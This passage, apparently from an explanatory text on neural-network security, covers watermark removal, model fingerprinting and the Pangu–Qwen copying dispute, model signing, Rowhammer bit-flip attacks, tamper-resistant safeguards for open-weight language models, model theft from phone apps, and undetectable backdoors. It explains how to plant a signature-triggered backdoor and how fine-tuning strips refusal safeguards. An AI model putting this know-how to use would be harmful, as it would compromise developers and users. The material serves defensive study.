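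*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a better clean-up method. It runs the altered network on test inputs and looks for neurons whose outputs are always zero or always proportional to one another. In the split version above, the first two neurons always give the same output, so the method merges them and adds their outgoing weights, 1 + 2 = 3. Merging the cancelling pair gives a neuron with an outgoing weight of 5 − 5 = 0, which the method can delete. It then adjusts every later layer that uses these neurons.

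Jiang and colleagues report that all nine kinds of mark returned to their original scores in four image classifiers when the verifier could confirm that the cleaned-up weights matched the owner's clean copy, apart from order and scale. Without that confirmation, scores for eight of the nine schemes mostly stayed near 50%, the score expected by chance, and only RIGA scored about 90% or more.

In a court case, Alice would normally have her clean copy. But if Bob's weights match hers after reordering and rescaling, the match is already strong evidence of copying, so the watermark adds little unless it identifies which customer leaked the network. The method also can't carry its corrections through attention or layer normalisation, which occur throughout large language models.

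### Marks in language models

A trigger set for a language model usually consists of secret prompts. The owner trains the model to give a fixed reply to each prompt, then sends the prompts to a suspicious service. Researchers often call these replies fingerprints, although they are watermarks in the sense used here. *KinGuard* (2026) compares its method with two of this kind, IF-SFT and Chain&Hash.

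Bob runs the service, so he sees each prompt Alice sends and can change each reply. If he notices a strange reply, he can block it, which makes that prompt useless to her. Alice therefore needs many prompts whose replies don't look strange. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that let a dishonest host evade ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. Earlier tests had mostly covered changes that honest users also make, such as fine-tuning.

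*KinGuard* trains the model further on a special collection of texts instead of teaching it fixed replies. It then splits each text in half and tests statistically whether the model treats these texts differently from others. Bob has no single odd phrase to block, but Alice has to base her case on many small differences.

Watermarks for generated text usually depend on an extra step while the model is writing, which anyone who has the weights can skip. Other schemes alter the weights so that the model's ordinary output contains a detectable mark. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) present such a scheme in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* and prove that the mark is "unremovable" under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. Some such assumption is necessary, since an attacker who had the unmarked weights, or knew how to produce an equally good model,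 could use that model instead.

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two older models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. The more effective of their two attacks, which added random changes to the weights, reduced the detection rate to 50% only when the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. The theorem also covers more sophisticated attacks, but only by attackers who fit its assumptions.

*OpenStamp* (2026) puts its watermark in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. It detected marked text better than earlier methods, including after the text was paraphrased or the model was fine-tuned. It leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work, but using the mark as evidence requires knowing how often it appears by chance.

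### Recognising a network without a mark

A model fingerprint is the neural-network version of a software birthmark. Alice doesn't have to prepare anything, so she can use it for networks she released years ago.

The simplest fingerprint is the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually moves them only slightly, so researchers can compare two networks by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for lists of weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared the original language model Mistral 7B with a compressed copy and got 0.998, versus 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But Bob can ruin this comparison by reordering the neurons.

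Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a trait that doesn't depend on the order of a model's weights. A language model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of a text, has four weight matrices in each layer, called Q, K, V and O. The researchers calculate the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its weights spread, and plot it layer by layer to get four curves for each model. They then adjust for overall scale and calculate how strongly two models' curves correlate.

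The curves barely change during ordinary fine-tuning, but Bob can change them deliberately. Suppose the standard deviations of V in three layers are 1, 2 and 3. He multiplies V by 3 in the first layer and by ⅓ in the third, and divides O by the same numbers in those layers. The model's answers stay the same, but the curve for V is now 3, 2, 1, and its correlation with the original is −1.

Products of weights are harder to disguise. In the two-neuron network, the product of the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights was 2 × 3 = 6 before Bob's rescaling and 20 × 0.3 = 6 after it. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It multiplies attention matrices together and calculates the product's singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rescaling and reordering don't change these singular values.

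Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use as a signature how quickly similar values in a single matrix fall from largest to smallest. They assembled a collection of up to 499 models. In one example, Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which was fine-tuned from it, had nearly identical signatures, while Llama 2 had a clearly different one. Bob can't change the signature by reordering neurons or multiplying a whole matrix by one number, but he generally can by rescaling each neuron separately, as in the two-neuron example.

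Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines several fingerprints, so Bob has to defeat all of them. If two models differ in the traits he can easily alter but match in those he can't, that suggests one is a disguised copy of the other. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. It can also analyse mixtures of models. If every weight in a mixture is 0.7 times the weight in model A plus 0.3 times the weight in model B, the same is true of the weights in the sample, so the tool can calculate the proportions from them. In one test, it came within 0.011 of the published values.

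In a trial with 15 models of documented origin, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and produced no false matches in 107 other comparisons. That is a good result, but 107 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-match rate of 1%. A tool with that rate would still get through 107 independent comparisons without an error about a third of the time. If it checked one unrelated model against all 37 base models, it would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false match as the worst failure, so the tool gives no verdict in doubtful cases. It can't detect distillation, because a distilled network has new weights.

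If Alice can only query Bob's service, she has to compare answers instead of weights. *DistDNA* (2026) identifies models this way but warns that similar answers do not prove copied weights or shared ancestry. A mistake is most likely when the true model is not among the candidates, because some other model will still be the closest match.

### False claims

Alice can also be the dishonest one, inventing evidence that Bob stole her network when he trained his own independently.

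Falsely claiming ownership of a network takes almost no effort with a mark like Uchida and colleagues' if nobody checks when the accuser chose the key. The accuser takes any finished network and picks a random row of numbers for each bit of a message, such as their name. If a row gives the wrong bit, reversing the sign of every number in it gives the right one. The network then appears to contain the message. Adi and colleagues point out that the original scheme doesn't explicitly address fraudulent claims. A dated commitment to the key prevents this kind of fraud.

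Commitments don't prevent false ownership claims based on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a network gets them wrong. Some adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool networks that other people trained separately. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an accuser who registers transferable examples as evidence of ownership. The suspect's network then gives the registered wrong answers, even if its developer has never seen the accuser's network. The accuser can register the examples before the suspect's network exists, so the date on the record is genuine.

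The attack succeeded against every scheme that followed the general procedure Liu and colleagues had identified, and against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested false claims against three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, and sometimes closer.

These results undermine the figure of 1 in 10²⁰ for the trigger set of 20 patterns. That calculation assumes that independent networks give random answers, but a dishonest accuser chooses inputs that make them give predictable ones. A court could guard against this by running the same inputs on several other networks that the accuser had no chance to copy or influence. If those networks also give the registered answers, the suspect's matching answers are not evidence of copying.

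Fingerprints that use the weights can have the same problem if they also depend on an input. HuRef, a fingerprint for language models, combines the weights with a piece of text. *SELF* (2025) describes a search for a text that makes two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, look alike. After 100 rounds, their similarity had risen from 28% to 95%, although neither model had changed. The paper's own fingerprint avoids this by using only the weights. Letting a neutral party choose the text should also help.

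### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 72 billion weights. Such a model contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis by Yoon and colleagues, who accused Huawei of "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by converting it into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

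The four attention curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations between 0.867 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar patterns outside the attention mechanism. Yoon and colleagues then examined models whose origins were public. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as the original, and the curves of a smaller Qwen model stayed similar after Alibaba upcycled it into a mixture-of-experts model.

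Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on its Ascend chips, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. HonestAGI's analysis was deleted from GitHub, though archived copies remained.

The score of 0.927 is high enough to need an explanation, but it is hard to say how unlikely it would be by chance. Unrelated models already score well above zero, presumably because weights in many networks change with depth in similar ways. Any two curves that rise with depth can correlate strongly, as 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 do, with a correlation of 0.98. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so a standard significance test, which counts each layer as separate evidence, can overstate the significance of a high score. Twelve models are a small sample for judging how often high scores occur,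 and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9.

HonestAGI's accusation doesn't fit the usual kinds of false claim well. Both sets of weights were public, so the group couldn't have altered them, and its method uses no specially chosen inputs. It could still have picked a statistic that happened to favour its accusation. An independent analysis using other fingerprints would test this, but Bin Adil and Aamir wrote a year later that the dispute had continued with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis. By contrast, an investigation in 2024 showed that developers had copied much of Llama3-V from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

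Huawei's code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice shows that Huawei reused some code, which is common and often permitted, but it is little evidence of whether Huawei copied the weights. A former employee also alleged that Pangu had reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

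Even conclusive proof of shared weights wouldn't establish that Huawei had broken the law, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. The more damaging charge was that Huawei had falsely claimed to have trained its model from scratch. Huawei could answer that charge by giving an independent examiner its training logs and early saved versions of the weights. A network trained from scratch starts from random numbers, so its earliest versions should not resemble Qwen.

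## Detecting and resisting changes to a neural network

Watermarks and fingerprints help Alice recognise her network after Bob has changed it. Her honest customers only want to know whether the file they downloaded is exactly the one she released. They can check this with a hash or signature, which works as well for a network as for a program because both are just bytes, and they have no reason to bypass the check.

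### Signing a model

A published model is usually a folder with several files of weights, some settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing the whole folder at once. The publisher's tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. The customer's tool verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

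If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing a single manifest that lists all the files prevents this. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

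Some large publishers have adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google built a prototype of automatic signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The prototype signs each upload with the uploader's account identity and records the event in a public log. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental in *Granite trust, safety and security*.

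### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI points out that a valid signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can also sign a model that contains a backdoor.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, which wrap a user's text before the model receives it. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes an attack that alters the computational graph, the part of some model files that lists the operations and their order. The weights stay the same, so a checksum of them doesn't detect the change. Signing the complete folder and verifying the signature before use would stop both attacks.

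Many people download a quantized version of a language model instead of the signed file, so that it fits on their own computer. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. A third party usually makes the quantized file, whose hash is unrelated to the original's. The third party can sign the new file, but this shows only who made it. To confirm that it came from Alice's weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes.

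In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. For example, GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings.

These settings matter because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both steps in one operation and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Compilers differ in whether they merge the two steps. The quantizer picks a scale for each small block of weights by comparing rounding errors, so a tiny difference can change its choice and the bytes it stores.

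Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed an unusual amount of information. Using only what was published, they could not reproduce any files of the most common 4-bit kind. After adding the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors. One setting gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Better records would therefore solve much of this problem. They wouldn't expose a malicious original model, because quantizing it honestly also produces the expected bytes.

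### Flipped bits in memory

A customer who verifies a model before loading it can still miss changes made while it runs. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and repeatedly reading one row can make charge leak from nearby rows until a bit flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, is useful to someone who shares a graphics processor with the victim but has no permission to write to the victim's memory. Bob doesn't need it because he can edit his copy of the weights.

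In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, flipping eight bits on an Nvidia A6000. One flipped bit can change a weight enormously. The 16-bit format they attacked uses five bits for the exponent. For a weight of 0.5, these bits are 01110, or 14, which represents 2^(14 − 15). Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768.

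A single flip of this kind cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flips in the bits that hold a number's less significant digits changed the accuracy of the five tested networks by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker can't choose which bit of memory will flip, but can influence which weight the victim's program stores there. On average, the attacker needed eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy.

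The simplest defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. On the A6000 it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Nvidia recommended it, and it stopped the attacks known at the time.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC with a larger attack, causing between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia models, compared with 16 in the earlier work. Hundreds of blocks had two flips and two blocks had three, more than this kind of ECC can repair. With ECC switched on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. The researchers also used such errors to take control of the host computer. The attack caused no flips on the newer cards they tested or on those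 with other types of memory.

In updated guidance relayed by the research-computing network OSG (2026), Nvidia no longer treats error-correcting code (ECC) memory as a complete solution and also recommends restricting which parts of the host's memory the graphics processor can reach. Confidential computing gives one customer the whole processor, which should prevent other customers from corrupting that customer's weights.

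### Checking weights while they run

Software can also look for flipped bits. Continually scanning billions of weights with ordinary hashes would take far too much computation, according to *SilentStriker* (2025). Researchers have therefore designed lighter checks that exploit how these attacks work.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, observed that attackers nearly always flip the top bit of an 8-bit weight, which changes it by 128. RADAR sorts the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a total M, and keeps two bits of the result:

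⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Take a group with the weights 5, −3 and 10. The total is 12, and both bits are 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of 5, it becomes −123 and the total becomes −116. Both bits are now 1, which exposes the change.

An attacker who also flips the top bit of −3 turns it into 125. The total is 12 again, so the check doesn't detect the changes. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If it reverses the sign of the second weight, the total changes from 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 to −123 − 125 + 10 = −238, which changes the second bit. Without the key, the attacker can't tell which pairs of flips will cancel.

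In tests on ResNet-18, flipping ten well-chosen bits reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy to between 61% and 66%, depending on group size. The check added less than 1% to the running time.

Large language models are harder to protect by monitoring their output. Early attacks made models produce nonsense, but SilentStriker chooses bit flips that leave the text fluent and make the answers wrong, so the errors look like ordinary mistakes. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) repairs such damage with an error-correcting code. It protects the most important bits of the most sensitive layers and stores the code's extra bits in the least important bits of other layers, so the model takes up no more memory. A secret key scatters neighbouring weights across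 different blocks of the code, which makes it hard for an attacker to cause more errors in one block than the code can correct.

After SilentStriker reduced an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70% to 37%, SANAI restored it to 70%. SANAI's design assumes, however, that errors hit the protected layers and spare those that hold the repair data. *SILK* (2026) authenticates 4-bit weights as the processor loads them and adds 0.2% extra data. Neither method covers the intermediate results that a server saves to avoid repeating work. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing these results separately and recalculating any whose hash has changed.

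### Why a network can't guard itself

All these checks are part of the hardware or program that runs the network. They are designed for an attacker who controls neither, but Bob controls both. In an ordinary program, he had to find Alice's guards among code that he needed. With a network, he can leave out her program and load the weights into any of several free programs that do the same arithmetic, much as he might open a picture in a different viewer. The weights contain no instructions, so they can't compute a hash, crash or repair themselves.

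Alice could encrypt the weights so that only her program can read them. She would then have to hide the key in the program, as with the film player, or rely on trusted hardware. She can't encrypt the weights if she wants to publish them for anyone to use.

Her remaining option is to choose the weights carefully, since many sets work about equally well and some may be harder than others to adapt to a particular purpose. Research on this has concentrated on open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights but want to withhold certain abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The goal here is to keep those abilities from returning, whatever else Bob changes, rather than to detect his changes.

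### Training against a simulated attacker

Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, or use unlearning, which is additional training meant to remove knowledge. A few steps of further fine-tuning can undo either. This may be partly because fine-tuning tends to leave a model's abilities in place and add only a thin "wrapper" over them, a finding by Jain and others quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

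Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, include the attack in the training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats two levels of training:

1. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to bring back the forbidden ability.
2. At the outer level, the trainer measures how far the attacker got and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less.

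The outer level looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is a penalty that is high if the safeguard fails with those weights, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_retain keeps the model useful. It grows if the model predicts ordinary text less well, or if its internal values on that text drift from what they were before this training. Without L_retain, the training could succeed by setting the weights to random numbers. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

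An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each original weight through every step of the attack, which would take a great deal of computation, so TAR uses an approximation. If the attack moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, for example, TAR calculates whether a small increase from 1.3 would raise or lower the penalty, then applies that correction to the original 1.0. This treats the attack as if it added 0.3 whatever the starting point, which is roughly true for small changes.

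The choice of penalty mattered a lot. One obvious penalty pushes the attacked copy's predictions on the forbidden subject to be as wrong as possible. With it, the model learned to make the attacker's error very large for the first few steps, but the error soon fell. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with a penalty that favors spreading the attacked copy's predictions evenly over the possible next tokens. With this penalty, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run.

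They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including many that they hadn't used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, because someone who could afford a large part of the original training could build an unrestricted model anyway. In the earlier calculation, this resistance affects only C, the cost of the first success. Once one attacker has restored the ability and published the weights, everyone else can download them for almost nothing.

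### How far to trust the tests

The main results for TAR average a model's scores over all the attacks, which can hide a failure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If 25 attacks leave the model at 25% and one restores its score to 65%, the average is 26.5%, which looks like success even though an attacker needs only the one method that works.

O'Brien et al. report that in later tests, Che et al. and Qi et al. found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. Qi et al. also found that small changes in how a test was run could reverse a reported result. Fine-tuning involves many arbitrary choices, such as the order of the examples, and a defence that works for only some of them offers little protection against an attacker who can try others.

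*TamperBench* (2026) aims to make such results comparable by applying nine attacks to 21 open-weight models under a common procedure. However, an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested safeguards against two known attacks that involve no training and concluded that the harmful knowledge was still in the models. The paper proposes including one of these attacks in the safeguard's training, which helped against that attack and against fine-tuning but doesn't remove the knowledge either.

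### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material by filtering its training data in two stages. The first stage flagged documents that contained at least two key terms from a list. The rest, more than 90% of documents, passed without further checks. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then examined the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

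Among several models with 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch, those trained on filtered data did much worse on questions related to biological threats and no worse on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, over ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards did.

This is the strongest result of its kind, but the attack still used only about one token for every 1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training data. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't protect a model that already exists. It also works better for knowledge found in recognisable documents than for an ability that a model could piece together from many harmless ones.

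A filtered model can also use information it never learned, as O'Brien and colleagues' models often did when given relevant text with a question. It helped to add a second safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, but none of the combinations they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists protection against this use of outside information as unsolved.

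*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can prevent later training on harmless-looking data from giving a model abilities it doesn't have yet.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Hashes detect any change to a network, but only if the customer has a trustworthy hash to compare with. Suppose Alice pays a contractor to train a network for her. No clean copy exists to hash, so she can only test the network she receives. It may contain a backdoor, which makes it give the contractor's chosen answer whenever an input contains a secret trigger.

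In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that Alice's tests can be hopeless. Their first construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. Say the network classifies black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Changing the lowest bit of each pixel is invisible to the eye, and the 784 lowest bits have room for a 512-bit signature. The contractor adds a part to the network that reads those bits and checks whether they are a valid signature on the rest of the picture:

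if the signature is valid, return the contractor's answer; otherwise return the normal answer.

The added part can consist of ordinary units, because these can act as the logic gates that a signature check requires. Of the two keys, it contains only the public one. To activate the backdoor, the contractor signs a picture with the private key and writes the signature into the picture's lowest bits.

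Alice can run the network on as many pictures as she likes, but she will see a difference from a clean network only if she finds a picture with a valid signature, which would mean forging the signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. Even someone who has seen pictures with working triggers can't make a trigger for a new picture, because each signature is valid for only one picture.

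This protects the backdoor only from someone who can't see the network's weights. Alice has the weights and might recognise the part that checks signatures. In theory iO could disguise it, since iO can make a program that accepts a secret input look like one that rejects every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer is made of fixed random numbers, so that training adjusts only the later layers. The contractor uses the agreed data and training method, but chooses the "random" numbers to contain a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem related to learning with errors.

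The second result covers a narrow class of networks, not large language models with ordinary training. It rules out a general test that could certify any network as clean from its weights alone. Some real backdoors may still be detectable, because a careless attacker may leave plenty of evidence. Alice could prevent this particular attack by supplying the random numbers herself and repeating the training to check the result. Repeating the training would be expensive for a large network, and rounding differences like those in quantization could make an exact match difficult.

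### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Alice may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. If she replaces the lowest bit of every pixel with a random bit, she destroys any signature stored there and hardly affects normal pictures. This only works against backdoors that rely on those bits, and a contractor who expected it could hide the signature where randomizing them wouldn't destroy it.

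For some tasks, a more general method works. Suppose Alice knows that the correct function has the form ax + b, with results reduced modulo 101, but she doesn't know a and b. The contractor's network computes 3x + 5 correctly except at x = 40, where it returns 0 instead of 24. Alice wants the answer for 40 but doesn't trust the network, so she picks two random numbers, r = 17 and s = 60, and asks for three other values:

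f(40 + 17) − f(17 + 60) + f(60) = 75 − 34 + 84 = 125,

which leaves 24 after division by 101. The random numbers cancel, and she gets the correct answer without ever asking about 40. Each of the three inputs is random on its own, so the chance that any of them hits the one bad value is at most 3 in 101. She can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

In 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers used this idea to remove undetectable backdoors for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a simple polynomial. Alice has to know in advance that her task has this structure. Nobody knows of a comparable formula for recognising pictures or writing text.

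## Hiding what a neural network contains

A signature shows whether a network has changed but does not keep its contents secret. Alice may want secrecy if she ships the network inside an app, because every customer then gets the weights. Obfuscating the weights would achieve little, since they are already hard to interpret and Bob can run a copy without understanding them.

Alice therefore has to decide what to hide. She may want to hide the weights, which are the costly result of training, or the architecture, which is the number and type of the layers and the way they connect. She may also want to keep the network's ability to herself, such as spotting forged identity cards, but Bob might reproduce that with different weights and a different architecture. Hiding the weights doesn't necessarily hide the architecture. Huang, Zheng and colleagues' 2026 survey of AI on phones, also called *SoK*,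 describes an attack that infers the architecture from the phone's power consumption.

### Models taken from phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the model file.

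An app with an encrypted model has to decrypt it before use, so the researchers ran the protected apps and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted version. The paper reports in one place that 66% of the protected apps leaked their models, and in another that 43% (347 apps) did. Developers often license models from the same suppliers, so those 347 apps used only 18 different models, and one theft can affect many products.

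Later studies used larger collections. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites one that found 16,500 models in more than 200,000 Android apps. It also cites DeMistify, a tool that extracts a model and runs it with the app's own code. The tool worked for 1,250 of 1,511 apps. But in a small pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), searching memory failed for nearly half of the encrypted models.

### Disguising the model

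*ModelObfuscator* (2023) disguises a model without encrypting it. The tool gives layers random names, so a standard image-processing layer called "conv2d" might become "wripyx". It also moves the weights out of the model file and adds layers and connections that don't affect the output. Huang and colleagues report that this slows the model by only about 1% but uses about 20% more memory.

The app still has to run the right calculation for each layer with the right weights. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that records the weights as each layer loads them. It finds the fake layers by altering each layer's calculation and checking whether later results change. The tool recovered 98.76% of the weights and identified fake layers with 99.89% accuracy.

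The same researchers' defence changes the weights in one layer and reverses the effect in a later one, so the original weights never appear in memory. For example, it could multiply one layer's results by 4 and divide by 4 further on. This reduced the recovery rate to 52.52%. However, the altered weights still give the right answers, so Bob can copy them along with the code that runs them, which is why Sun and colleagues didn't count obfuscated models as protected.

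Developers can also compile a network into machine code, which leaves no separate model file to find, but *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a decompiler for such programs. MMGuard protects a model by making it give wrong answers without a key that belongs to its app. But the app calculates the key on Bob's phone, where he can watch the calculation.

### Scrambled weights and a protected key

To make a copy useless, Alice has to withhold something the network needs. She can keep it in a trusted execution environment (TEE). One scheme, NNSplitter, alters about one weight in 50,000 and stores the correct values in the TEE. Without them, the network's accuracy fell to 10%.

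Alice could put the whole network in the TEE, but most TEEs on customers' devices have little memory and can't use the graphics processor (GPU). In tests reported in *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025), running the whole network in the TEE made it 112 times slower. Some early designs protected only the most sensitive layers and left the others readable, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) showed that this was insecure.

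Many newer schemes do the heavy arithmetic on the GPU with scrambled weights, then unscramble the results in the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) compares this to a lock and key. The simplest schemes reorder and rescale the columns of each weight matrix, much as Bob did with neurons to erase a watermark.

Suppose Alice fine-tunes a public network, and one layer of her version has three columns: (3, 1.2), (0.9, 4) and (−2, 2.1). She multiplies them by 3, 2 and 0.5 and moves the last one to the front. The GPU then works with this matrix:

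| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Bottom row | 1.05 | 3.6 | 8 |

For the input (1, 1), the GPU adds each column and returns 0.05, 12.6 and 9.8. The TEE divides these by 0.5, 3 and 2 and restores the order, which gives 4.2, 4.9 and 0.1, the correct results for Alice's layer. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications for each input vector, while the TEE does 768 divisions.

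Bob can download the public network that Alice started from. There, the same layer has the columns (3, 1), (1, 4) and (−2, 2). He divides the bottom number in each column by the top one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public network | 0.33 | 4 | −1 |
| Scrambled network | −1.05 | 0.40 | 4.44 |

The value −1.05 is close to −1, 0.40 to 0.33 and 4.44 to 4, so Bob knows the original order. This works because rescaling changes a column's length but not its direction, and fine-tuning had barely changed the direction. He then shrinks (9, 3.6) to the length of the public column (3, 1) and gets about (2.94, 1.17). Alice's true column is (3, 1.2), and a little training can correct most of the remaining error.

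*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this attack against five published schemes. Real columns contain hundreds of numbers, which makes the matches much clearer. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next-closest column. The attack put over 99% of the columns back in the right place and recovered their lengths with over 98% accuracy.

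Bob also needed some training data, but less than 1% of the amount Alice had used. In one test, judging whether film reviews were positive, the stolen network was 91.74% accurate. Bob would have reached 91.86% with unscrambled weights and 55.28% with only the public network and his small data set. The attack requires a public network as a starting point, so it wouldn't work directly on a network Alice had trained from scratch.

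### Stronger scrambling, and how it failed

Wang and colleagues proposed a fix called ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. The TEE can subtract the effect from the GPU's results with little computation. ArrowCloak worked well against the original attack. The stolen networks were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as ones Bob could train without the scrambled weights.

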